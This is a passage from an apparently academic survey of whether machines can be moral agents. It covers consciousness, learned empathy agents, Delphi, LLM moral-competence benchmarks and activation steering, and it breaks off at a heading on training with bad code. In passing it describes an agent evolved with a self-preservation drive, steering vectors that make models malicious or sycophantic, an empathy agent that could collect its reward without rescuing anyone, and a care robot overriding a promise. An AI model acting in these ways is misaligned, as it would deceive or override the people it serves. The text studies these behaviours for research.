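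A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. For Semler, this means noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason, and changing course when the reasons change. If Aleks's quickest way home would injure a bystander, he has to notice the danger, count it against that route, and take the longer one. Véliz says an agent also has to "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler answers that people often feel it but sometimes have to act against their strongest feelings. She adds that if we discovered that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that the person was unresponsive to reasons.

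EVR reasoned well about moral problems but behaved badly. His case shows at most that human brains need something that emotion normally supplies, which is compatible with Semler's view. She accepts that consciousness may help humans act morally. A machine would need something else to do the same job, such as a large enough $w$ in the home-care robot.

The last capacity Semler considers is moral understanding. She uses Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. None of this obviously requires feeling. Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agents need affective empathy, or sharing what others feel, because psychopaths lack it even though they can work out what others feel. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly,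 or may fail to be moral agents for other reasons, such as poor self-control.

Semler also denies that understanding a harm requires having experienced it. Someone can understand that being a refugee matters morally without having been one, and people know it is wrong to make octopuses suffer although nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus. Véliz answers that we don't need to have felt every kind of pain, but do need some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents have to explain why some experience, however slight, makes the difference.

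During surgery, one patient may thrash about under anaesthetic but feel nothing, while another feels every cut but can't move because of a drug. A machine that had never felt anything could learn from brain recordings that the second patient needs help, and it could explain that people will do almost anything to avoid such pain. A doctor who has felt pain knows something more about why it is so bad, but it is hard to say whether the machine needs this knowledge to be answerable for ignoring the patient. If it knew that he was suffering, knew that it ought to help and could have done so, it would be odd to excuse it because it had never felt pain itself.

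Semler also considers Véliz's view that we are moved to act well partly by imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause. She points out that people sometimes do what is right without expecting to feel better for it, and she thinks a machine without feelings could still want others to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

Finally, she denies that she has weakened the concept of moral agency, arguing that the being she describes acts for moral reasons and can explain when it has done wrong. But she accepts that her argument won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions, as Strawson's followers do. This is a serious limitation, since many people expect a wrongdoer to feel remorse as well as admit the wrong and pay for the damage.

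Gudmunsen also rejects the consciousness requirement, arguing that people are good at recognising moral agents without knowing who is conscious. One could reply that we do know other people are conscious, so Gudmunsen applies the argument only to non-humans. But people have had little practice at recognising non-human moral agents, so it is hard to know whether they are good at it.

### How much to require of a moral agent

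Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a much lower standard in 2004, one that doesn't require a mind. They thought an agent must be interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it does these things). An agent that can also do good or harm is a moral agent. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which we describe it.

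By this definition, a thermostat that learns its own schedule could be a moral agent. It responds to the temperature, comes on by itself in the morning, and changes its schedule when people adjust the dial. If it learns the wrong schedule and a tenant falls ill from the cold, it has done harm. Floridi and Sanders say that such a system is accountable but not responsible, and that we might respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Those are sensible ways to deal with a faulty thermostat, but they amount to repairing it rather than blaming it. Their definition makes the four-step argument easy to accept, but only because the conclusion no longer implies that a machine could be answerable for what it does.

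The philosopher James Moor distinguished more kinds of agent in 2006. Sharkey gives his four categories with examples:

- **Ethical impact agents** are machines whose use has moral effects. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for instance, reduced the use of enslaved boys as riders.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have good behaviour built in, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent moral considerations and use them to work out what to do.
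- **Full ethical agents** can make moral judgments and justify them. A typical adult, who has consciousness, free will and thoughts about the world, is one.

Moor thought engineers should try to build explicit ethical agents. He left open whether machines could ever be full ethical agents, because nobody can be certain that future machines will lack the necessary abilities.

Some machines are hard to classify. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, which blocks attacks that would break the laws of war. Sharkey thinks it may be closer to the cash machine than to an explicit ethical agent, even though it represents those laws, because it works only on the battlefield and its programmers largely decide its verdicts in advance. Alan Winfield's team built a robot that stops other robots from falling into a hole. When two were in danger at once, it sometimes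 went back and forth between them because its programmers had given it no way to choose.

Danaher uses a similar scale, and says that a robot can be an ethical agent without being responsible for what it does. He thinks much of the opposition to artificial moral agents disappears once we separate ethical agency from responsibility. He is probably right, but this doesn't answer the many critics who object to the idea that we could hold a machine responsible. The distinction is useful for deciding what to build, but it doesn't bring a cash machine any closer to being a moral agent in the sense of the four-step argument.

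### Design and evolution

Gudmunsen thinks ordinary artificial systems can't both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, as a moral agent must. A machine that gives good moral answers by relying on what people have told it is deferring to them, like a man who visits his sick mother only because his wife says he should. A machine left to find its own values might be autonomous but ignore moral reasons. Gudmunsen allows that some special designs might avoid the problem, but concludes that designed systems generally aren't autonomous enough to be responsible.

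If that is right, organisation isn't enough for moral agency. Two robots could be identical in every detail even though engineers wrote the first one's values yesterday and the second developed the same values over twenty years. They would make the same choices tomorrow, but on Gudmunsen's view only the second might be responsible for them. To keep the four-step argument, we would have to make the first premise require the right kind of history, or deny that history matters. Given his view of people like Mr Puppet, Fischer might not think that being designed stops the first robot from being responsible.

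Gudmunsen's solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Researchers in artificial life study programs that copy themselves with small variations and compete to survive. Human ancestors came to respond to moral reasons through natural selection, and Gudmunsen thinks artificial organisms might do the same without anyone choosing their values.

Sharkey would not accept this. She says that even if robots evolve, people will have decided what counts as success and so remain responsible for the results. Her point is strongest when engineers reward particular behaviour, as a dog breeder does. It is weaker if they set up an environment without knowing what will survive in it, though they would still be responsible for running the experiment.

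A second problem is that selection doesn't reliably favour good values, an objection Levy also raised to Casebeer. Artificial organisms that compete for resources might evolve to be kind to their own group and cruel to others. Evolution could make them autonomous without making them moral. Gudmunsen admits that such organisms might not quite be moral agents, but thinks they would probably still respond to some moral reasons.

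Upbringing is another possibility. Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz suggested in 2014 that robots might have to grow up among people and learn moral norms from how people react to them. Few people think parents deprive their children of autonomy by teaching them to share, partly because the children can later question what they learned. A robot that could also question what it learned might come to own its values in much the way Fischer and Ravizza describe, even if engineers had designed its learning system.

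### Whether something could be answerable but impossible to wrong

If Semler is right about consciousness, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, argues that being a moral patient is closely tied to the ability to experience satisfaction or suffering. On this view, a machine that felt nothing could not be wronged, however well it understood the wrongs it did to others.

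Most philosophers seem to assume that a moral agent must also be a moral patient. But all the uncontroversial examples of moral agents are human adults, who can suffer, so they don't show whether an agent must be able to suffer. Semler finds no immediately obvious reason to rule out an agent that isn't a patient, and leaves the question open. Some philosophers think that a being without consciousness could be a patient, in which case her artificial agents would have some rights after all.

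Suppose a home-care robot promises to wake a woman for her daughter's wedding, then lets her sleep because it decides she looks too tired. It could understand her complaint, admit it should have kept its promise, arrange a visit from her daughter, and keep such promises in future. That covers much of what we want from someone who has let us down. But it couldn't feel sorry, and there would be no point in making it suffer. People who think serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer will conclude that we couldn't hold the robot fully answerable, while those who see blame mainly as a demand for acknowledgement and change might say we could.

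The relationship would also be oddly one-sided. The robot would owe the woman honesty, but she could lie to it without wronging it. The rules people hold one another to usually protect them all, but this robot would have to accept rules that never protected it. Semler thinks beings without consciousness could be moral agents but couldn't play every role in a moral community. Friend might be one of the roles they couldn't play, since friends can usually hurt each other.

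### Asking how to treat machines instead

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe reviewed this debate in 2020 and concluded that many participants were talking about different things. Someone who uses Floridi and Sanders's definition and someone who uses Himma's can disagree about whether a machine is a moral agent even if they agree on what it can do. Behdadi and Munthe proposed asking instead how far we should include machines in the practices where we normally treat one another as responsible agents.

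Semler agrees that the debate is confused but thinks a clearer definition would solve it. She worries about any approach that starts from our relationships with machines, because a robot's friendly face can affect how we treat it, and companies have an interest in making their products appealing. Someone might feel close to a voice on the phone and then discover it was an automated recording. For Semler, the discovery matters because it shows the voice lacked the abilities the caller had assumed.

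This is a good objection to letting our feelings about machines decide the matter, but Behdadi and Munthe are asking what we should do. A hospital that uses a program to decide which patients see a doctor first has to decide now who will answer for the program's mistakes, without waiting for philosophers to agree about consciousness. But to decide well, the hospital needs to know much of what Semler wants to know. If the program can't recognise that it has treated someone unfairly, a complaint addressed to it will achieve nothing. Even if it can, blaming the program might let the hospital and the manufacturer avoid paying for harm they could have prevented.

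## Artificial agents built on network models of morality

Some designers have used network accounts of morality to plan artificial moral agents, although philosophers have not agreed on whether a machine could be a moral agent. In this section, "artificial moral agent" means a system designed to act as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. Some of these plans became working programs, while others remain largely unimplemented.

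### Rules from above and learning from below

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished two ways to build such a system. In a top-down design, engineers choose a moral theory or a list of duties and program the machine to apply it, as Arkin did with the laws of war. In a bottom-up design, they let the machine develop dispositions from examples, rewards or competition, somewhat as children and evolving species do.

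Suppose a robot serves meals at a shelter. A top-down robot might follow the rule that nobody gets a second meal until everyone has had a first. Its owners know what it will do, but it will refuse a second meal to a diabetic whose blood sugar is falling if others haven't eaten. A robot that learned from thousands of decisions by human volunteers might make an exception for the diabetic. But if the volunteers gave polite people larger portions, the robot might too, and nobody could find that bias by reading its code. Wallach and Allen thought designers would probably have to combine the two approaches.

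### Howard and Muntean's evolved networks

In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), Howard and Muntean describe an agent that learns patterns in human conduct instead of following rules. They adapt the moral functionalism of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who hold that moral words get their meaning from their role in a network of shared beliefs. Part of knowing what "unfair" means, for instance, is knowing that people who get less than others may have grounds for complaint. Howard and Muntean treat virtues similarly, as dispositions that we identify by what they lead an agent to do.

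They also say that their model illustrates moral particularism, which Jackson and Pettit rejected. The two ideas are compatible if a network can learn the pattern but nobody can state it briefly.

In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, Muntean and Howard (2016) describe an agent that receives data about how people typically behave and learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it should predict behaviour consistent with the data.

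For training, they recommend neuroevolution. A computer generates many random networks and tests them all on the same cases. It discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and tests the new generation. A simple way to score a network is by the proportion of cases in which it agrees with the data:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of cases classified as in the data}}{\text{total number of cases}}$$

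If a network agrees on 150 of 200 cases, it scores 0.75. A copy with one altered connection that agrees on 152 scores 0.76, so it is more likely to have descendants. One method, NEAT, also adds units and connections as it runs, so designers don't have to decide the network's size in advance.

Howard and Muntean take an example from Garrett Hardin, who in 1974 compared a rich country to a lifeboat. The boat has 50 people aboard and room for 10 more, and another 100 are in the water. We could present this to a network as four numbers: the people aboard, the places, the swimmers, and the swimmers taken in. Taking in all 100 would sink the boat, so most people would label it wrong. Hardin also opposed taking in 10, because it would leave no margin of safety, but many people would call it a duty. A network trained on Hardin's labels would leave all the swimmers in the water, yet it could score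 as well as one trained on his critics' labels.

Howard and Muntean offered their code and data on request. But according to *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021), they left out the details of the implementation and gave only partial results, from an experiment in which networks learned to detect irregularities in moral data. So they had run some networks, but the full agent was still a proposal.

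Stenseke also thinks the plan is infeasible, because searching through all possible networks would take infinite computing power. Just twenty units have 380 possible one-way connections, so there are $2^{380}$, or about $10^{114}$, ways to wire them, even before choosing weights. But evolution doesn't try every possibility, and Stenseke accepts that similar methods have worked in limited applications. His better objection is that the search might never produce good moral agents.

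An evolved agent's behaviour depends heavily on what the search rewards, since an algorithm such as NEAT has no built-in bias toward honesty over survival. Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, used NEAT to optimise an agent with a drive for self-preservation in a text adventure game, to study the ethical implications of such drives.

Howard and Muntean use their networks mainly to try to explain one capacity, sorting acts, which Guarini's networks also had. The networks don't explain what makes the sorting correct, because data on typical behaviour show only what people do.

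Howard and Muntean also claim that evolution makes their agents more morally autonomous, which would affect whether the agents are answerable. Stenseke replies that finding patterns independently is not moral autonomy. Gudmunsen is more hopeful about evolution, but only if nobody chooses the agents' values. A search that rewards agreement with human data doesn't meet that condition.

### Stenseke's virtue networks

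Stenseke's own design has a separate network for each virtue. He describes an agent that encounters another agent in need of help:

1. An input network classifies the situation as one that involves courage.
2. The courage network assesses the risk and selects an action.
3. The agent acts.
4. An outcome network classifies what happened.
5. A reward function checks whether the outcome brought the agent closer to its goal.
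6. If it did, a learning system makes the courage network more likely to choose the same action next time. If not, it makes that action less likely.

The input and outcome networks would learn from labelled examples, while the virtue networks would learn from reward. The reward function represents eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Stenseke calls the agent's goal its e-type, which might be to gain praise and avoid blame, to keep as much food as possible, or to give food away. The agent's e-value is how much of that goal it has attained.

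In the simplest version, courage is a single unit with a weight between −1 and 1, and the agent takes risks for others if the weight is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight starts at 0.25 and rises or falls by 0.1 after each rescue, depending on whether the agent gets what it wants. An agent that wants praise and receives it after each of three rescues ends with a weight of 0.55. An agent that wants food and misses a meal each time ends with a weight of −0.05 and stops helping, even though its learning system has worked as well as the first agent's.

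Agents could also learn from role models. Others had proposed that machines should imitate virtuous people, but Stenseke points out that people disagree about who is virtuous. He suggests that agent $X$ should take agent $Y$ as a role model if

$$\text{e-type}(X)=\text{e-type}(Y)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{e-value}(Y)>\text{e-value}(X)$$

In other words, $Y$ has the same goal and has achieved more of it. This condition is easy to check if agents can read each other's goals, but it excludes much of what people learn from role models. An agent that hoards food might copy the most successful thief, but never a generous neighbour, because the neighbour has a different goal.

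Stenseke imagines Ewa, who wants only fame and fortune until a wise elder convinces her that she is neglecting love and friendship. His conditions for a role model would exclude the elder. He hopes role models might help agents change their goals, but he would need different conditions for that.

The 2021 paper proposes this design without running it. It suggests applying the design to the tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests ruin something they share. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner a profit of 10 but costs every herder 2 in lost grass. The owner gains $10-2=8$, while the group loses $10\times 2-10=10$. If every herder adds a cow for this reason, they all end up worse off. Stenseke suggests having a program search for goals that would let individuals satisfy their own needs while the whole population prospers.

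He soon built a simulation based on such a situation and reported that his agents learned to deal with its cooperation problems. This result is better evidence than a diagram for the claim that virtue networks can learn useful dispositions. But cooperation isn't always virtuous, since a gang of thieves also has to cooperate.

Stenseke deliberately avoids asking whether his agents would be answerable for their actions. Like Behdadi and Munthe, he thinks designers should ask what part a machine ought to play in human practices and who should be responsible for it. A companion robot for elderly people and a self-driving car would need different virtues.

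### Agents that share another's pain

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences started from brain research instead of virtue ethics. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an attempt to imitate affective empathy, the sharing of another's feelings. They based it on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

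The program's main agent, A, first learns to recognise its own pain. It moves around a grid and predicts where each step will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, the collision damages its steering, so that a command to go right sends it left. The program measures the damage by comparing the predicted and actual positions of the agent's five corners:

$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[(x_i^{\text{pred}}-x_i^{\text{act}})^2+(y_i^{\text{pred}}-y_i^{\text{act}})^2\right]$$

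Each grid square is 25 units wide, so an agent that ends up two squares from where it expected to be has an error of $5\times 50^2=12{,}500$. Any error above zero counts as the same amount of pain.

When A is in pain, it turns red and sees its own colour. Its artificial neurons send brief pulses, as nerve cells do. When a sending neuron fires shortly before a receiving one, the connection between them grows by

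$$\Delta w = 0.25\,e^{-\Delta t/10}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the gap in milliseconds. A gap of 5 milliseconds adds about 0.15, but a gap of 50 adds less than 0.002. The neurons that make A red are still firing when A sees the colour, so connections form between seeing red and turning red. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another red agent activates A's own pain neurons.

Some of A's neurons now work like mirror neurons, because they are active both when A turns red and when it sees another agent turn red. Others are active only when A turns red. Feng and colleagues say these neurons allow A to distinguish its own pain from another agent's.

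In the rescue task, a second agent, B, is trapped in a danger zone, and only a switch on A's side can let it out. B gets hurt and turns red, which activates A's pain neurons. At first A touches the switch by accident. When B escapes and recovers, A's pain stops, and A learns from this relief to go straight to the switch. But A has nothing else to do in this task, so helping requires no sacrifice.

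### One decision, step by step

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave A a task of its own. A gets 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step. There is also a place where it can relieve B's distress. A's pain neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons, so relief raises dopamine and gives A a further reward:

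$$\delta = S-P,\qquad D=30\,\delta$$

Here $S$ is how strongly the dopamine neurons fire, $P$ is the program's prediction of $S$, and $D$ is the empathic reward. The program updates $P$ by the same rule that described the child learning to share a toy, again with $\alpha$ at 0.2. A's total reward is its task reward plus $D$.

Suppose A is four squares from its goal when B turns red. B's rescue point is two squares away in the opposite direction. With invented firing rates, the decision works like this:

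1. A sees red, its pain neurons fire, and its dopamine rate falls to 0.2. Assume the expected rate is now 0.2 as well.
2. If A continues to its goal, it takes four steps and earns $10-4=6$. B is still in distress, so there is no empathic reward.
3. If A turns back, it takes two steps to the rescue point and six to its goal, which leaves $10-8=2$.
4. But at the rescue point B turns green, A's pain neurons stop firing, and its dopamine rate rises to 0.7. Then $\delta$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 15, for a total of 17.
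5. Over many attempts, the larger reward strengthens the connections that make A turn back.

The researchers lower A's empathy by adding connections that inhibit its pain neurons. If B's distress then lowers the dopamine rate only to 0.6, relieving B gives a $\delta$ of 0.1 and a $D$ of 3. Turning back is now worth 5 instead of 17, so A does better by continuing to its own goal. The actual program adjusts its connections as it runs instead of comparing totals, but the totals show the incentives it learns from.

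The trained agents' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. An agent whose pain neurons fired at 95% of the maximum rate helped in every episode. Agents at 70% helped in 5 to 9 episodes out of 10, those at 45% in 3 to 6, and those at 10% in none. Agents with moderate empathy helped more often when the rescue point was close.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated what share of A's total reward came from empathy, and found that A began to help when this share was above 0.473. If the task reward is 10, the empathic reward has to be about 9:

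$$\frac{D}{D+10}>0.473 \;\Rightarrow\; D>8.98$$

They point out that more empathetic people also tend to give more weight to others' interests. But in their program, the empathy setting largely determines the size of the empathic reward, so the correlation almost follows from the design and is weak evidence that human empathy works this way. The multiplier of 30 works much like $w$ in the home-care robot, which set how much weight the robot gave to another person's condition.

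The design does supply the link between recognition and motive that DeMoss's account lacked, but A has a motive to help only because its designers connected its pain neurons to its reward. A also has the same weakness as the home-care robot that could close the door on an old man's groans. If a fault turned B green while B was still in danger, A would get its reward and leave.

*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a small network with two hidden layers of 17 units each. One unit receives signals both from units that respond alike to the agent's distress and its partner's, and from units that respond differently to the two. This unit is connected to the helping action, and the paper interprets it as a basis for affective empathy. That interpretation would be more convincing if switching off the unit stopped the agent from helping but left its other behaviour intact.

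*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) is also a simulation study without human participants. Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour in robots, but most of this evidence comes from programs helping other programs. None of it shows that an agent could understand a complaint or explain why it hadn't helped, both of which an answerable agent would need to do.

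### Whether the designer supplies the morality

These systems learn how to act, but their designers set their goals. Feng and colleagues say that people did not set A's reward in advance, because it comes from A's own internal model. Nobody gave A points for touching the switch, but the designers decided that seeing red should activate A's pain neurons and that relief from this pain should count as a reward. Zhao and colleagues are more open about their choice. They adopt the principle that agents should never be indifferent to others in distress, and increase the empathic reward so that it takes priority. Stenseke likewise calls his reward function a "top-down backdoor" for values.

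Critics can object that the designer supplies the morality and the machine only learns to carry it out. If the pain neurons stimulated dopamine instead of suppressing it, A would find B's suffering rewarding, and the same learning procedure would teach A to avoid the switch.

A natural reply is that parents also give their children values, and we don't conclude that a girl's generosity belongs to the father who taught her to share. If values from outside could never become an agent's own, no human would be a moral agent either, so the objection doesn't show that a trained machine can't be one.

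But parents have less control than designers. A father can praise his daughter for lying to a friend, but he can't decide whether she feels bad when the friend cries. She also meets other adults and children, who react differently to her lying. Zhao and colleagues could decide both what A encountered and what it found rewarding.

Children can also come to reject what their parents taught them. Stenseke distinguishes learning what leads to good results from learning what is good, and most of his design concerns the first. He is cautious about letting machines change their goals, because they might adopt values that conflict with human ones. He is also puzzled by how anyone could use their present values to judge whether other values would be better.

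Ewa could do this because she cared, at least a little, about more than fame and fortune, so the elder had something to appeal to. An agent with a single goal has no other concern to judge that goal by. Giving it several goals might help, but A already has two rewards and just adds them together. The agent would also need to consider whether one goal should count for less. Designers who worry about safety have good reason not to allow this, but without it the comparison with upbringing is much weaker.

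The comparison also doesn't show that the designers chose the right goals, since parents can teach cruelty as well as kindness. Relieving distress is a good goal in a grid where distress always means danger, but a child may cry because a nurse is about to vaccinate her. If A could relieve her distress by stopping the nurse, its reward would train it to do so.

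## What large language models show about learned moral competence

Zhao and colleagues chose their agents' rewards and gave them one kind of moral problem. Large language models learn about conduct from a far wider range of material. Developers first train them to predict text, including novels, court judgments and advice columns, and then train them further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Paul Churchland thinks people acquire moral skills from a long series of examples. If a network can do the same, language models should already have some of these skills.

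Large language models can show how much moral skill a network can gain from changes to its weights, and whether that skill carries over into conduct. They can't show whether examples without rules are enough to teach moral competence, because their training text also states many rules. They also learn mostly through language, which Clark thinks helps people form moral categories.

### Delphi

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a language model morality directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a system for commonsense moral reasoning. Delphi takes a short description of an act and produces a verdict such as "it's rude". Its makers started with a language model that had 11 billion weights and some training in common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people who do small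 paid tasks online. Without being given a rule about bears, Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compare this with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two general-purpose models from OpenAI. They conclude that developers need to teach models morality explicitly.

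The Delphi paper's own results suggest that the models had already learned a good deal before they were trained on moral examples. Delphi scored 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. No network could learn from scratch what people think about subjects as different as lying and noise in libraries from so few cases, so most of the necessary knowledge must have come from the earlier training. GPT-3's score also rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, with no change to its weights.

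The public sent Delphi over four million queries and soon found odd verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it acceptable to spend \$15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend \$15 billion. Visitors could easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website added a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also struggled to judge unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

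The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, and a study cited in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that Delphi's principles fit liberal Western views. The 2025 paper therefore describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. This makes it much like Levy's anthropologist. Delphi's accuracy is good evidence that a network can learn from examples how a group uses its moral words, but it is not evidence about conduct, because Delphi only produces verdicts.

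### Right answers and right reasons

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, their main distinction is between moral performance, which requires only appropriate answers, and moral competence, which also requires that the model produce those answers because of the considerations that matter morally. The difference should matter to a hospital that wants help allocating organs, because a model that gets familiar cases right for the wrong reasons may fail on an unfamiliar one.

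The road-map describes three obstacles to testing for competence. The first is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model that answers a trolley problem well may have been trained on thousands of discussions of such problems. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to invent cases that are unlikely to appear in any training data, such as their example in which artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child.

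Another obstacle is that many considerations can bear on a case while others are irrelevant. Deceiving your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether you deceive her on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers can change one such detail at a time. If $R$ is the proportion of relevant changes that alter a model's verdict when they should, and $I$ is the proportion of irrelevant changes that alter it, a simple score would be

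$$C = R - I$$

A model that responds to 80% of the relevant changes and 30% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.5. A model that picks between two verdicts at random changes its verdict about half the time in both cases, so it scores 0.

The third obstacle is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures, and Freire and colleagues add that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own.

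Churchland might object to how people describe the facsimile problem. On his account, a child who has learned about cruelty from examples is also applying patterns from her training, so the use of learned patterns can't distinguish imitation from competence. The distinction depends on which patterns a system has learned. For example, a model's verdicts should change with the victim's suffering if it has learned to detect cruelty, but with the wording if it has learned only to detect angry words.

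Models have often failed tests of this kind. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) mentions another in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Joshua May, a co-author of the road-map, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

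Another approach is to challenge a model's justification for its verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes asking critical questions about each step of a model's argument, on the theory that a model that is only imitating should fail when someone attacks the specific inferences it relies on. This test is harder to pass than a request for a verdict, but the training text also contains many replies to objections, so a model might imitate those too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) looks for structural conditions that any competent agent should meet, rather than using human answers as the standard.

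### What the scores measure

Older tests mostly checked models' verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a review of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that such tests may not measure the reasoning that models need in real use. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: finding the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when more information is needed. The first and last abilities matter because the important facts in real situations aren't identified in advance.

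In a 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues found that language models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard short cases, but several models did worse than humans when they had to pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Newer models may score differently. Researchers also define moral competence differently, which leads them to different conclusions about what models can do, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

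The most ambitious test so far is *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), which has 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. A model writes an analysis, and an automated judge decides which points the analysis covers. *MoReBench* reports that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests do not predict how well they do on these dilemmas.

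Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. An essay can be good without mentioning everything. They asked models to write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' content these covered:

| Model | Essay score (%) | Checklist coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
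| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists didn't meet MoReBench's requirement that the points be general. Rewriting the checklists to meet it raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average, so the original scores understated what the models could do.

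The checklist results are less convincing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have most of the moral knowledge the task requires. They may be right, but many dilemmas raise similar issues, so a generic list of honesty, harm and the interests of everyone affected might cover much of any philosopher's checklist. Researchers could test this by comparing each model's checklist with the philosophers' checklist for a different dilemma. If coverage stayed near 80%, the measure would show little about how well models understand particular cases.

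Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers raised. Over 100 cases and 11 models, 5,748 points were unique to the models and 2,542 to the philosophers. GPT-5.4 helped judge which points were unique, and its own checklists had by far the best ratio, which is a reason to repeat the count with human judges.

Even if the coverage figures are right, listing considerations on request is easier than noticing them unprompted. A manager who could list the ways to humiliate an employee might still not notice when he has humiliated one. Churchland thought noticing such things was the central moral skill.

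### Moral directions inside a model

Churchland had no recordings from the layer of neurons where he thought moral concepts were. Researchers who have a language model's weights can read every unit, and they have found some of the structure he expected. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes work by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who found a direction in the activation space of models such as GPT-3 that matched human ratings of how acceptable various phrases were.

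Freire and colleagues warn that being able to read information from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's answers change. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with what they called persona vectors, in two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted a model to answer questions in a malicious way and in a benign way, averaged the activity in each condition, and subtracted one average from the other:

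$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{p}_{\text{malicious}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{v}$$

Adding a multiple $c$ of this difference to the model's ordinary activity $\mathbf{h}$ made its answers more malicious, and subtracting it made them less so. The same method worked for flattery and making things up.

The two averages are prototypes in Churchland's sense, so the invented white-lie example can illustrate the effect. The prototype of lying was at (0.9, 0.2) and the prototype of kindness at (0.2, 0.9), so subtracting kindness from lying gives (0.7, −0.7). Once you remembered how nervous your friend was, your remark about her speech was at (0.5, 0.65) and counted as a kindness. Adding half the difference moves it to (0.85, 0.3), only about 0.11 from the lying prototype. The researcher moves the pattern directly without changing the facts, whereas someone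 arguing with you would have to draw your attention to different facts to move it.

These experiments support Churchland better than any brain scan has so far, because they show that distances and directions in an activation space play some of the roles he proposed for them. But the experiments were done on machines, and a direction for general malice is much cruder than the separate regions he imagined for lying, betraying and stealing. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* also notes that researchers can trace causal links between internal states in smaller models but can't yet confirm that a moral verdict depends on morally relevant considerations.

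### Training on bad code

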